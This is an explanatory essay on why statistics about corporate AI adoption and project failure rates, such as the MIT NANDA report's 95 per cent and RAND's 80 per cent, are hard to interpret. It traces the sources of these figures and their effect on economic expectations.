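# How weak statistics on company AI adoption shape beliefs about AI's economic future

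## What an adoption or success rate measures

Companies were using artificial intelligence to score loan applications and spot fraud long before 2022. ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in November of that year, made the technology available to any office worker. Statistical offices, central banks, universities and consulting firms have since regularly published figures on how many companies use AI and how many gain from it, and these figures vary widely. The best known comes from a 2025 report linked to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which put the share of organisations getting no return from generative AI (AI that produces text, code or images on request) at 95 per cent. The official US adoption rate, the share of firms that use AI under the Census Bureau's definition of use, was about 18 per cent at the end of 2025. Some other surveys from those months give rates several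 times as high.

Investors, officials and forecasters quote adoption and success rates as early evidence of what AI will do to profits and growth. Much of the difference between these rates comes from counting different things. A reader who knows what each figure measures, among whom and when, can often see why two figures differ without concluding that one is false.

### From access to profit

An insurance company with 400 employees, for example, might have office software that comes with an AI assistant. Every employee then has *access* to AI, including those who have never opened the assistant. *Use* begins when a claims handler pastes in a long letter and asks for a summary. Later the company has ten handlers spend three months trying a system that drafts claim decisions. This is a *pilot*, a limited trial before any decision to use the tool widely. If the trial goes well and all the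 handlers start using the system every day, it is in *production*. The company has a *measured benefit* if it checks whether handlers settle more claims than they would have without the system and finds that they do. The system has a *profit-and-loss impact* only if it changes the company's costs or revenue by enough to show in its accounts.

Researchers often fail to distinguish these stages. Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, complains that they use "adopting", "using", "investing in" and "implementing" AI interchangeably and seldom say which one their data measure. Castellacci also points out that one firm can have many AI applications at once. The insurer might have a customer chatbot in production, the claims system in a pilot and a fraud detector it abandoned last year, so no single stage would describe the whole firm.

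Use covers a wider range of behaviour than any other stage. Goldschlag (2026), in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, distinguishes formal use, which a firm has built into its production process, from ad hoc use. Goldschlag adds that some workers use AI without knowing it, because it is part of other specialised software. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) similarly distinguishes use in at least one business function from integration into recurring processes, and attributes the gaps between published adoption rates to differences in which layer they measure.

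An adoption rate doesn't measure how much a firm uses AI. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI sells to companies, uses four measures of intensity, none of them complete on its own: the share of employees active in a week, messages per employee, messages per active user, and the volume of text the model produces per employee. In the same data, larger firms are more likely to adopt the product, but among adopters, larger firms use it less per employee. Adoption rates and intensity measures can therefore rank the same firms in opposite orders.

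Many systems are dropped between pilot and production, sometimes for good reason. A company that stops a trial after three months because the tool was poor has used the pilot as intended. Other systems do well in the trial and badly afterwards, perhaps because the ten handlers who volunteered liked new software and the rest did not. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* asks evaluators to consider, at every stage from small internal test to full roll-out, how far the findings will hold at a larger scale.

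A measured benefit can be large for the project but too small to notice in the company's accounts. Suppose the claims system costs the insurer $200,000 a year and saves it $500,000. The net gain of $300,000 is a return on investment of 150 per cent (the net gain divided by the cost), but only 0.15 per cent of the company's $200 million revenue, and the claims from one bad hailstorm would exceed it. An executive who reports an excellent return and an executive who reports no effect on profit could both be describing this system. Castellacci expects benefits to be harder to demonstrate when an application is meant to win customers than when it is meant to cut costs, and hardest when it is meant for research.

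### One thousand firms

A hypothetical economy has 1,000 firms and 100,000 workers. For simplicity, each firm has tried at most one AI system of its own, and every such system began with a pilot in the past year.

Somebody has access to an AI tool in 900 of the firms, and in 620 at least one employee used one for work last month. 200 firms started a pilot. Of those pilots, 50 have led to production, 75 have stopped and 75 are still running. Of the 50 firms with a system in production, 25 have measured its effect and 25 have not. 20 found a benefit, which in 10 firms is large enough to see in the accounts, and 5 found none. The 50 firms with a system in production employ 45,000 people and include most of the very large employers.

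Every headline in the following table is true of this economy.

| Headline | Numerator | Denominator | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine in ten firms have AI | 900 firms with access | 1,000 firms | 90% |
| Most firms use AI | 620 firms with any use | 1,000 firms | 62% |
| Nearly half of workers are at firms that run AI in production | 45,000 workers | 100,000 workers | 45% |
| Just one firm in 20 runs AI in production | 50 firms | 1,000 firms | 5% |
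| Three in four AI pilots have not reached production | 150 pilots | 200 pilots | 75% |
| Four in five firms that checked found a benefit | 20 firms | 25 firms that measured | 80% |
| 95 per cent of AI pilots have had no visible effect on profit | 190 pilots | 200 pilots | 95% |
| Almost no firm profits visibly from AI | 10 firms | 1,000 firms | 1% |

The *numerator* of a rate is the number of cases that meet the test, such as the 50 firms with a system in production. The *denominator* is the total number of cases in the group being measured, and changing that group can affect the rate as much as changing the test. The same 50 firms are 5 per cent of all firms but 25 per cent of firms that ran a pilot. The 45 per cent in the table comes from weighting each firm by its number of employees. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) explains that an employment-weighted rate should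 generally be higher than the share of workers who use AI themselves, because it counts a firm's whole staff once the firm has adopted. All 400 of the insurer's employees go into the numerator even if only the claims handlers use its system.

Small changes of wording do the most harm near the bottom of the table, where 190 pilots have "no visible effect on profit". A headline that shortened this to "no benefit" would be false, because 10 of the 190 have a measured benefit too small to show in the accounts. Another 25 are running in firms that never measured the benefit, so whether they have any is unknown.

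The 75 pilots still running are *censored*, which means that observation ended before their outcomes had time to occur. If the insurer began its three-month pilot four weeks before a surveyor telephoned, the result should be recorded as "not yet", but a surveyor who records only "yes" or "no" would put "no". Counting all unfinished pilots as failures gives a failure rate of 75 per cent. Leaving them out gives 75 failures in 125 finished pilots, or 60 per cent. Even that may be too high, because if companies drop bad tools within weeks but take a year to approve good ones, failures will be overrepresented among the finished pilots. Only a later survey of the same 200 firms would show the final failure rate.

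### Samples and comparisons

Surveyors usually collect answers from only part of the population, called a *sample*, and a different random sample would have given a somewhat different result. A *confidence interval* is a range around the estimate that reflects this chance variation. ONS, the UK's statistical office, calculates the usual 95 per cent interval as the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, and explains that about 19 of the intervals from 20 random samples would contain the true value. For a share *p* in a simple random sample of size *n*, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If a researcher picks 40 pilots at random from a large population and finds that 10 reached production, the estimate is 25 per cent and the interval runs from about 12 to 38 per cent. With 4,000 pilots and the same share, it would run from about 24 to 26 per cent.

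That arithmetic assumes a random sample, and company surveys often fall short of one because of *self-selection*, meaning that firms decide whether to answer and those that do may differ from those that don't. Suppose a survey company writes to 1,000 firms drawn at random from a large country in which 62 per cent of firms use AI. Half of the users reply, since they have something to report, but only a quarter of the non-users do. The survey company receives 310 answers from users and 95 from non-users, and reports an adoption rate of 77 per cent with an interval of roughly 72 to 81, well above the true rate. Writing to ten times as many firms would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. The UK government's *Standard Errors*, a technical chapter on surveys, defines bias as error that does not average out to zero however often one repeats the survey. *Sampling errors and confidence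 intervals*, from the British workplace-safety regulator HSE, likewise cautions that an interval leaves out non-response bias and measurement error.

Measurement error can come from who answers a survey and how they interpret the question. A clerk may not know which AI tools the company's engineers use. An executive may know, but Allen suggests that senior leaders now face pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency, whereas soon after ChatGPT appeared, security worries may have led people to hide it. If that is right, part of any rise in reported adoption could reflect greater willingness to admit AI use. Allen treats this as a possibility that still needs research. The effect of wording is better established. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes a near-doubling of the official US adoption rate to a change in the question.

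A claim about benefit also requires a *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened in the same company without the AI tool. Nobody can observe this, so evaluators have to estimate it, usually from a comparison group. Suppose the insurer's handlers each settled 20 claims a day before the new system and 24 after. A before-and-after comparison would put the system's effect at four more claims a day. But handlers in another office without the system went from 20 to 23 over the same months, because the storm season had ended and the claims were simpler. The better estimate of the effect is therefore one claim a day. The UK government's *Quality in policy impact evaluation* rates simple before-and-after designs as weak because many other factors could have changed the "after" figure.

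Goldschlag observes that the longer a firm uses AI, the less able it is to separate the effects of AI from those of other investments it made in the meantime. Executives surveyed long after adoption can therefore no longer estimate AI's effects well, but if they are surveyed soon after adoption, many projects won't have had an outcome yet.

### From an adoption figure to an economic expectation

People outside these companies care about the figures because they seem to indicate how the AI industry and the whole economy will do. They infer that if firms use AI, they will pay for it, and AI companies will turn that revenue into profits that justify the money now being spent on data centres and chips. They also infer that workers at firms using AI will produce more per hour, which will raise national productivity and growth.

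Adoption and success rates only loosely track AI companies' revenue. An employee who uses a free chatbot counts as a user but pays nothing. An insurer testing a claims system pays for it throughout the pilot, whether or not the pilot succeeds, so failed pilots reduce the AI company's revenue only when customers decline to renew. Spending may also be very concentrated. Allen raises the possibility that heavy use in a few areas, such as software engineering, could by itself justify the investment. If so, the share of all firms that use AI would be a poor guide to whether the investment is justified.

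Revenue may then fail to become profit. In *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability*, a June 2026 speech to central bankers, the economist Tobias Adrian (2026) said that high AI valuations depend on firms and households continuing to pay for the best models at scale. He worried about competition from free open-source models, which limits what a provider can charge, and about competition among the leading providers. Adoption could rise every year while this competition reduced earnings.

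Forecasters estimate AI's effect on national productivity by multiplying, roughly, three quantities: the share of economic activity that AI could help with, the share of that activity in which firms adopt it, and the average gain where they do. Suppose the first is 30 per cent and the average gain is 25 per cent. If a forecaster uses the 62 per cent of firms with any AI use as the adoption share, the economy gains about 4.7 per cent. With the 5 per cent of firms that have AI in production, it gains about 0.4 per cent. Both inputs are wrong, because the adoption share should be the share of work that people do with AI, weighted by the value of that work, which a count of firms doesn't measure.

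Serious forecasts are more careful, but they are still sensitive to the adoption rate they assume. *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, a 2025 OECD paper by Filippucci and colleagues, estimates that AI will add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the countries most exposed to it. That range comes from three scenarios, which assume slow, medium and fast adoption, according to SUERF's brief on the paper. Even with the right adoption path, the estimate could still be wrong. The OECD's *Miracle or myth?* (2024) explains that the national result also depends on links between sectors, how demand responds, and how easily labour and capital can move.

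Inferring company results from national statistics is no more reliable than the reverse. Productivity data would be flat if AI had small effects, but also if large effects were delayed because firms were still reorganising. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026) finds that the literature has not settled which is the case.

An adoption figure can still move markets before it is clear whether any of these links holds. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) describes AI valuations as resting on very ambitious earnings expectations, and warns that disappointing news about the rate and form of adoption could lower those expectations and spread losses across asset classes and countries. Investors would only have to believe the news for this to happen, even if the number of firms using AI and what they get from it had not changed.

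## The claim that four in five AI projects fail

Before the NANDA report's 95 per cent, people writing about AI in business usually quoted a failure rate of 80, 85 or 87 per cent. Nobody has traced any of these figures to a count of AI projects. The 85 per cent figure comes from either a forecast about biased results or an analyst's remark. The 87 per cent figure appeared without a source in an article about a conference panel, and the 80 per cent figure was an estimate that a policy research institute repeated from elsewhere. A generation earlier, people quoted a similar failure rate for ordinary software projects, and critics explained in some detail what was wrong with it.

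### The 1994 figures for software

In 1994 the Standish Group, an American research firm, published the *Chaos Report* on corporate software projects. It classed 16 per cent as successful, 53 per cent as "challenged" and 31 per cent as failed. Successful projects finished on time, within budget and with all the planned features. Challenged projects finished late, over budget or with features missing, and failed projects were cancelled. Anyone who wanted a more alarming number could combine the last two groups and say that 84 per cent of projects did not succeed. Academics and consultants cited the report for years as proof of a "software crisis".

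Robert Glass, a software engineer and columnist, doubted that Standish had looked at typical projects. Two researchers had reread the original report and found that the firm had contacted a random sample of senior IT executives, "asking them to share failure stories". Executives who get that request will think of projects that went badly, so choosing the executives at random didn't make the projects representative. Glass admitted that he didn't know how much of the data came from this request, or whether Standish repeated it in later surveys. Standish had rebuffed researchers who asked about its methods. But Glass knew of a precedent from the 1980s. People had quoted a terrible failure rate from a study by the US government's audit office, until one researcher noticed that the auditors had openly said they were studying projects already known to be failing.

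*The Rise and Fall of the Chaos Report Figures* (Eveleens and Verhoef, 2010) criticizes Standish's definition of success, which covers only how well a project kept to its forecasts of cost, time and features. The definition penalizes a project for going over budget but not for coming in under. Suppose a manager's cost forecasts are as likely to be too high as too low. About half of that manager's projects will run over budget, so Standish would not count them as successful. A manager who doubles every forecast will almost always succeed by this definition, even though the forecasts are worse and the software is no better. Eveleens and Verhoef warned that companies that manage projects by these definitions will distort their own forecasts.

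They then applied the definitions to 5,457 forecasts from 1,211 real projects, worth hundreds of millions of euros in total, and found that the Standish figures did not reflect what happened in those projects at all. Their projects weren't a random sample of software projects either, so the test can't be used to estimate a true success rate to replace the 16 per cent. It does show that such a rate depends on the forecasting habits of whoever ran the projects as well as on the quality of the projects. Averaging over many companies doesn't fix this, because nobody knows how biased each company's forecasts are.

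### How 85 and 87 per cent became failure rates

In February 2018 Gartner (2018), an IT research and advisory firm, predicted that through 2022, 85 per cent of AI projects would "deliver erroneous outcomes" because of bias in the data, the algorithms or the teams managing them. Unlike Standish, which had run a survey, Gartner gave no data or method for its figure. The prediction appears midway through a press release about the plans of chief information officers, in a passage advising companies to build up their own data skills. In the survey that the release was about, 4 per cent of chief information officers had implemented AI, so there were still few projects to measure.

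A project that produces erroneous outcomes has not necessarily failed. A bank's lending model might wrongly turn down some applicants from one district because of a flaw in the old loan records. That is a problem for the bank and the applicants, but the model may still be in production and making money. A project can also fail without any bias, for example if nobody in the lending department trusts the model enough to use it.

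Packt's *Avoiding AI failure*, a book chapter, connects Gartner's sentence to the many articles that claimed 85 per cent of AI and machine learning projects "fail to deliver". It adds that the origin is uncertain because people seem to have interpreted the prediction so freely. Another possible source is a remark by the Gartner analyst Nick Heudecker. According to TheWAY (2019), in *Solving The Last Mile Problem For Data Science Project Success*, Gartner had estimated in 2016 that 60 per cent of data science projects were failing, and a year later Heudecker said the share was probably closer to 85 per cent. Unlike Gartner's sentence, his figure was about failure, but it was one analyst's opinion that the earlier estimate was too low, and it concerned data science in general.

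The 87 per cent figure can be traced back only to July 2019, when the technology news site VentureBeat (2019) reported on a panel with Deborah Leff of IBM and Chris Chapo of the clothing retailer Gap. The article said that only 13 per cent of data science projects, "or just one out of every 10", make it into production, and later gave Chapo's advice for avoiding the other 87 per cent. It gave no source for the number.

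The same figure appears in an earlier survey by Karl Rexer, who had surveyed data scientists regularly since before 2010. He reported that in 2017 only 13 per cent of them said their models *always* got deployed. The match may be a coincidence. If it isn't, somebody misread the survey badly, because the other 87 per cent would include a data scientist who had nine out of ten models deployed. In a 2019 survey by the consultancy NewVantage Partners, a similar 14.6 per cent of large financial and life sciences firms reported AI in widespread production. That figure counts firms rather than projects, and a firm can have several projects in production without calling its use widespread.

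Later writers rounded the number up and applied it more broadly. The Next Web's *Why 90% of machine learning models never hit the market* (2021) and Built In's *Why Nearly 90% of Machine Learning Projects Fail* both credit VentureBeat but apply the figure to machine learning models, whereas VentureBeat had written about data science projects. The difference matters because one project can involve many models. If a team trains 200 versions of a model to predict which customers will leave and uses only the best one, 99.5 per cent of its models never reach production, even though the project succeeds.

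Built In's title also uses "fail" for projects that "never reached production". In Packt's interview *Why AI projects fail*, a data scientist at a drug company objects to treating the two as the same and points out that over 80 per cent of vaccines fail too. The comparison is fair for exploratory work, where a company expects to try many ideas and keep a few. It is less reassuring for a company that budgeted around one particular system.

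### RAND's 80 per cent

*The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects*, published by the American policy institute RAND in August 2024, contained the figure that did most to establish "four in five". For the report, researchers interviewed 65 data scientists and engineers about why AI projects fail. Each had at least five years' experience of building AI or machine learning models. Fifty worked in industry and 15 in academia, and they were interviewed between August and December 2023, according to *Enterprise AI Deployment Failures and Outcomes in 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by the consultancy IntuitionLabs. The 20-page RAND report covers the interviews, the causes of failure and what to do about them. The researchers did not follow a set of projects and count how many failed.

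RAND cited the rate as background, writing that "by some estimates, more than 80 percent of AI projects fail", which it said was twice the rate for corporate IT projects without AI. *AI Apocalypse*, an article on a trade site, quotes the sentence in full, but its headline attributes to RAND the claim that 80 per cent of projects "crash and burn".

Even the comparison with IT is hard to interpret. If 80 per cent is double the ordinary rate, about 40 per cent of ordinary IT projects fail. Standish's figures would give a rate of 31 per cent if only cancelled projects count as failures, or 84 per cent if everything short of full success does, and double 84 per cent is more than 100 per cent. The rates are comparable only if they use the same definition of failure, and a rate taken from "some estimates" has no stated definition.

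Kahn (2022) reported similar estimates in *Want your company's A.I. project to succeed?*, a newsletter for the business magazine *Fortune*. He wrote that business leaders in a number of recent surveys had put the failure rate between 83 and 92 per cent, but he didn't name the surveys. The article is a profile of Arijit Sengupta, whose company Aible sells AI software and promises that customers won't have to pay unless they see a positive business impact within 30 days. A high failure rate among other AI projects makes that promise more attractive. Whether RAND relied on this article is unconfirmed. If it did, the 80 per cent figure rests on business leaders' impressions, from surveys that a reader can't look up.

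Some journalists reported RAND's wording carefully. ITPro attributed the rate to "research cited by RAND", though it also changed "more than 80 percent" to "as many as 80%". Others presented the rate as RAND's own finding. Tom's Hardware's *Research shows more than 80% of AI projects fail* did so in its title, and its text compared AI projects with technology startups instead of IT projects, although startups are whole companies and fail for different reasons. TechRadar's *Doomed to fail?* called the figure "new research" and added to its headline that most projects flop within 12 months, a time limit that is not in RAND's sentence. By May 2025, Cutter's *Why AI Projects Fail* (2025) had repeated RAND's sentence almost word for word but left out "by some estimates".

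According to MyBusinessFuture's *80% AI Failure Rate* (2026), an article in a German business magazine, RAND found in late 2025 that 80.3 per cent of company AI projects fail to deliver their promised value. The article describes the study as a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier results) of 65 documented projects. Companies supposedly abandoned 33.8 per cent of these before production, 28.4 per cent went into production without delivering the expected value, and 18.1 per cent never earned back their costs.

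MyBusinessFuture describes the 65 people in RAND's study as 65 projects and gives a failure rate of 80.3 per cent. That rate is impossible with 65 projects, because 52 failures would make 80.0 per cent and 53 would make 81.5. MyBusinessFuture also treats a 2026 Gartner survey as confirmation, although only one in five projects in that survey failed outright. And it says RAND found that most failed projects should have been stopped sooner, after three, six or nine months, when RAND recommended that leaders commit each team to a specific problem for at least a year.

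In another version from 2026, RAND studied 2,400 projects, but nothing in RAND's 2024 study supports this. Sneider (2026), in *The AI Failure Pattern Library*, credits a collection of more than 2,400 company AI initiatives to a firm called Pertama Partners. Someone may have attached that firm's sample size to RAND's better-known name. A collection of that size could at least produce a rate of 80.3 per cent, but it would be weak evidence about AI projects in general unless the firm had a sound way of choosing them.

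### Gartner's forecasts of abandoned projects

In July 2024, after ChatGPT's release, Gartner made another prediction, that by the end of 2025 companies would abandon at least 30 per cent of generative AI projects after proof of concept (a small build to show that the idea can work). Gartner expected the causes to be poor data, inadequate risk controls, rising costs and unclear business value (Gartner, 2024).

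IntuitionLabs describes this forecast as informed by a survey of 822 business leaders, but Gartner's release uses the survey to report what earlier adopters said they had gained. On average they claimed 15.8 per cent more revenue, 15.2 per cent lower costs and 22.6 per cent higher productivity. These figures favour AI, but they are no more reliable than the forecast in the same release. Business leaders supplied them in autumn 2023, within about a year of ChatGPT's release, and Gartner mentions no comparison with similar companies that had not adopted AI. A revenue gain of nearly 16 per cent from such a new technology would be astonishing. Gartner's analyst warned in the release that benefits depend heavily on the company, the task and the workforce.

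Gartner's *Why 50% of GenAI Projects Fail* puts the share of projects abandoned after proof of concept at 50 per cent or more "by the end of last year", which MyBusinessFuture gives as the end of 2025. If so, the 2024 forecast of "at least 30 per cent" was correct, and well exceeded. But Gartner is assessing its own prediction, and it doesn't say how many projects it looked at or how it learned what happened to them. It also gives the same four reasons for abandonment as the 2024 forecast, word for word and in the same order. A new study of abandoned projects could have produced the same list, but Gartner may simply have reused the old text with a new percentage. The title calls all of these projects failures, including any that a company was right to drop.

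In June 2025 Gartner (2025) made a similar prediction about agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. It expected companies to cancel over 40 per cent of agent projects by the end of 2027. In December 2026 that deadline is still a year away, so the forecast can't be judged yet. The release does include a poll of 3,412 people, but they were attendees at a Gartner webinar, and the poll asked about investment, not cancellations. Nineteen per cent said their organisations had invested significantly in agents and 42 per cent conservatively.

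Gartner based its forecast partly on the judgement that "current models" lacked the maturity to pursue complex business goals on their own. Companies will have replaced those mid-2025 models several times before the forecast's deadline. Gartner also complained of "agent washing", in which vendors relabel chatbots and older automation software as agents, and estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of agent vendors were genuine. This makes it unclear which projects belong in the forecast's denominator. A company that buys a relabelled chatbot and drops it after six months could be counted as cancelling an agent project even though it never had an agent.

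The forecast also leaves open which projects to count. Suppose companies had 100 agent projects under way in June 2025, when Gartner made the forecast, and start another 300 by the end of 2027. By then they have cancelled 60 of the original 100 but only 30 of the later 300, many of which have barely begun. That would be 60 per cent of the original projects but 22.5 per cent of all 400. The forecast would be right if it covered only the original projects, but wrong if it covered all of them.

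In the same release, Gartner also predicted that by 2028 AI agents would make at least 15 per cent of day-to-day work decisions autonomously, up from none in 2024, and that a third of business software applications would include agents. Many projects could be cancelled even as the use of agents grows this much, since companies that try many things will also drop many. Someone who quotes only the 40 per cent gives a gloomier picture than Gartner did, though the optimistic predictions have no more visible evidence behind them.

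### Causes without a rate

Thomas Davenport, an American professor who has written for decades about how companies use data and analytics, objects to all such figures because nobody has sampled AI projects systematically. Doing so would be difficult because there is no register of AI projects to sample from, whereas a statistical office can draw firms at random from a business register. Companies would also disagree about whether three chatbots on one website are three projects or one. An experiment that two engineers dropped after a fortnight may have left no trace outside their inboxes, while large public failures and successes that vendors have written up on their websites are easy to find.

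Davenport's objection doesn't show that 80 per cent is too high. If most quick experiments end in nothing, counting them all might give an even higher rate. IntuitionLabs, which sells AI advice and so has an interest of its own, concludes that the published studies don't support any single failure rate, because they cover different populations and project stages and define success differently. Even with a perfect sample, someone would still have to decide whether a finished system that nobody profits from has failed.

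Defenders of RAND can reply that its findings about causes could be true whether one project in five fails or four in five. The researchers asked experienced people how projects had gone wrong, and five explanations kept coming up. People misunderstood or failed to communicate which problem the AI was supposed to solve. Companies lacked the data to train a useful model. Teams chased the newest technology instead of concentrating on the users' problem, lacked the infrastructure to manage data and deploy models, or took on problems too hard for AI to solve. Asking for failure stories is a reasonable way to learn why projects fail, even though, as Glass saw, it makes any estimate of the failure rate unreliable.

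The reply is sound for the list of causes, but ranking them is harder. IntuitionLabs reports that 84 per cent of the practitioners RAND interviewed named leadership as the main cause of failure, which is a share of interviewees, not of projects. The interviewees were data scientists and engineers, and a panel of executives might well have blamed the engineers, though RAND's interviewees also criticised their own profession for adopting tools because they were new. Without a matching set of successful projects, nobody can say how much each fault matters. If leaders also explained the problem badly in most of the projects that worked, better explanations would rescue fewer projects than one might expect from the 84 per cent figure.

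The date of the interviews also limits the findings. People with at least five years' experience in late 2023 had spent most of their careers on models that a company trained for itself, often on its own records. A company that now subscribes to a general-purpose model doesn't have to gather training data first, so a shortage of data may stop fewer projects at the start, although the company can still pick the wrong problem.

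## The MIT NANDA report and its 95 per cent figure

RAND took its 80 per cent figure from elsewhere, but the people behind the 95 per cent figure collected their own data. *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025) tries to explain why so few companies seemed to profit from generative AI. Its four authors worked with Project NANDA, which began at the MIT Media Lab and develops ways for AI agents to find and deal with one another online. The report is 26 pages long and describes its findings as preliminary.

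The MIT NANDA report is based on structured interviews with representatives of 52 organisations, a survey of 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, and a review of more than 300 AI initiatives that companies had made public, all carried out between January and June 2025. It doesn't name the conferences, break the organisations down by size or industry, or explain how the 300 initiatives were chosen.

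An interviewer can ask what became of a particular pilot and why. A conference survey reaches only people who attend conferences and fill in the form. Public initiatives are the least suitable source for estimating a failure rate, because companies announce launches more readily than cancellations. Pooling the three sources would mean counting organisations, people and projects together. The MIT NANDA report does not specify which source produced the 95 per cent figure.

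### Six versions of one finding

The number 95, or its complement 5, appears in the NANDA report in at least six forms.

| Claim | Share of what | Test of success |
|---|---|---|
| 95% of organisations get zero return | Organisations | Any return at all |
| 5% of integrated pilots extract millions in value | Pilots | Millions in value |
| 60% of organisations evaluated enterprise tools, 20% reached a pilot and 5% reached production | Organisations | Production |
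| 5% of custom enterprise tools reach production | Tools | Production |
| Enterprise AI solutions have a 95% failure rate | "Solutions" | A marked and sustained impact |
| 5% of enterprises have AI integrated in workflows at scale | Firms with revenue above $100 million | Integration at scale |

The first two claims are a sentence apart in the executive summary but mean very different things. For example, the insurer's claims system had a return of 150 per cent without extracting millions. All six claims could be true only by a remarkable coincidence. They are more probably loose descriptions of one result.

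Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton business school, wrote in *MIT Report on Generative AI Deployments Criticized for Lack of Evidence* that he had read the report several times and still couldn't see where the zero-return claim came from. The list of interview questions includes one on whether the organisation had observed a measurable return on investment from any generative AI deployment. If 95 per cent had answered no, he argued, one would expect the report to say so, but it doesn't give the answers at all. He called on Project NANDA to release the data or retract the report. More than a year later, Zava (2026), in *The MIT '95% of AI Pilots Fail' Statistic Doesn't Hold Up*, also tried to reconstruct the figure and couldn't.

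Even if 95 per cent of interviewees had clearly answered "no", that would not have meant zero return. A company that never compared its costs before and after adopting AI would also have to report no measurable return. One interviewee, a procurement executive at a large drug company, said a tool might help the team work faster but "won't directly move revenue or decrease measurable costs", so the executive didn't know how to justify it to the chief executive.

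### The chart

Critics who searched for the source of the 95 per cent figure, including the podcast host Wiblin (2026) and the blogger Sean Goedecke, settled on a chart in the section about pilots. The chart has one set of bars for task-specific AI (tools a company builds or buys for a particular job) and another for general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. The last three rows of the table below are calculated by dividing figures in the first three.

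| | Task-specific tools | General-purpose chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 60% | 80% |
| Piloted | 20% | 50% |
| Successfully implemented | 5% | 40% |
| Successes among all organisations | 5% | 40% |
| Successes among those that investigated | 8% | 50% |
| Successes among those that ran a pilot | 25% | 80% |

The 95 per cent "failure rate" for task-specific tools therefore includes the 40 per cent of organisations that never looked at one and another 40 per cent that looked but didn't run a pilot. Of the organisations that did run a pilot, 75 per cent reported no success.

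Raynovich objects in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* that the chart has no sample sizes and that nobody can tell whether the 5 per cent is a share of all organisations or only of those that ran pilots. The executive summary, quoted in the third claim above, favours all organisations. If the figure were instead a share of the 20 per cent that ran pilots, only 1 per cent of all organisations would have succeeded, which is about half an organisation in a sample of 52. The better reading is therefore that 5 per cent of all organisations succeeded, or 25 per cent of those that ran pilots, though one line under the chart could have removed the doubt.

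The figure is still a share of organisations, not of pilots, so Wiblin goes too far in saying that a quarter of custom AI applications quickly turned a profit. If ten organisations ran five pilots each and two of the organisations had one success each, 20 per cent of the organisations succeeded but only 4 per cent of the pilots did. The claim that 5 per cent of pilots succeed might be right if the organisations in the sample typically ran several. Challapally and colleagues could have checked, because their interviewers asked each executive how many pilots the organisation had launched since January 2024 and how many it now used at scale, but they published neither total.

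The chatbot figures are even harder to reconcile with the claim that 95 per cent of organisations get zero return. The MIT NANDA report counts 40 per cent of organisations as having successfully implemented a general-purpose chatbot, but sets them aside because chatbots mainly raise individual productivity and don't affect profit and loss. Yet it accepts a productivity gain from a task-specific tool as success, even with no effect on profit. Under the same rule for chatbots, at least some of the 40 per cent would presumably have counted, and the share of organisations with no return would have fallen well below 95 per cent.

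Smaller discrepancies suggest that nobody checked the text closely. The report refers to eight major sectors in one place and nine in others. It puts sales and marketing's share of AI budgets at 50 per cent and then at about 70 per cent, and both figures come from asking executives to divide a hypothetical $100, not from records of spending. It also says that about 83 per cent of chatbot pilots went on to implementation, while its chart implies 80 per cent, though unrounded data might explain that difference.

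### Two definitions of success

A note under the chart counts a task-specific tool as successfully implemented if users or executives said it had "a marked and sustained productivity and/or P&L [profit and loss] impact". The methodology appendix instead defines success as deployment beyond the pilot phase with measurable key performance indicators (KPIs), such as the number of claims a handler settles in a day.

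The same tool could meet one definition but not the other. Suppose the insurer put its claims system into production and found that each handler settled one more claim a day. The system would meet the second definition, but it would not meet the first if the handlers and their managers thought the gain too small to remark on. If the claims director praised the system in an interview but nobody had measured its effect, it would meet only the first. The authors don't say which definition their interviewers applied, or what "marked" and "sustained" mean.

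Werbach points out that a tool can be unsuccessful under the first definition without having zero return. It may have produced a modest gain, or a large one that nobody mentioned. BigDATAwire's *MIT Report Flags 95% GenAI Failure Rate, But Critics Say It Oversimplifies* (2025) relays the same criticism, that the report's framing can make modest returns look like no progress. The definition can also overstate the number of successes, because an executive who championed a tool has good reason to remark on its success. Without measurements, nobody can tell whether successes were overcounted or undercounted overall.

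The timing of the measurements is another problem. The report says it measured the return six months after each pilot. Since the research ended in June 2025, a pilot had to finish by December 2024 to get its full six months. Interviewers asked about pilots launched since January 2024, so the count may include some that had only just begun. The report doesn't say whether it left those out, recorded them as unfinished or counted them as failures.

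Six months is short even by the report's own evidence. Enterprises, which the report defines as firms with more than $100 million in annual revenue, took nine months or longer to get from a pilot to full implementation. A large firm moving at that speed would still be installing the system when the researchers looked for its financial results. This censoring would affect large firms most, and it could explain part of another finding, that enterprises run the most pilots but convert the smallest share of them to use at scale. The report contrasts the enterprises' nine months with 90 days at mid-sized companies, but the 90 days is an average for "top performers" only, so the real difference in speed may be smaller.

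The MIT NANDA report acknowledges in its appendix that six months may be too short for complex systems and that this may lead it to understate success. But not every unfinished project would have succeeded with more time, and some systems that looked good at six months would have fallen out of use by eighteen months.

### Bought and built tools

The NANDA report later compares tools that companies develop with an outside partner to tools they build themselves. The partnerships reached deployment about 67 per cent of the time and the internal builds about 33 per cent. If these are success rates, the combined rate must lie between them. With three internal builds for every partnership, it would be about 42 per cent, far above 5 per cent and well above 25.

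Part of the gap could come from the definitions, since a tool can be deployed without markedly affecting productivity or profit. But the executive summary describes the 5 per cent as the share that *reached production*, which is hard to distinguish from deployment. The 67 per cent also covers only partnerships with "learning-capable, customized tools", which may be the better ones. But the 33 per cent for internal builds has no such limit, and it is still too high to be consistent with the 5 per cent.

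Another explanation is that these success rates are really shares of all deployments. The accompanying table gives the figures as 66 and 33 per cent under the heading "% of Deployments", which, read literally, means that two-thirds of the tools in use came from partnerships and one-third from internal teams. The report says its researchers saw far more attempts to build than to buy, and admits that they lack precise data on the total number of attempts. Nobody can calculate a success rate without that number.

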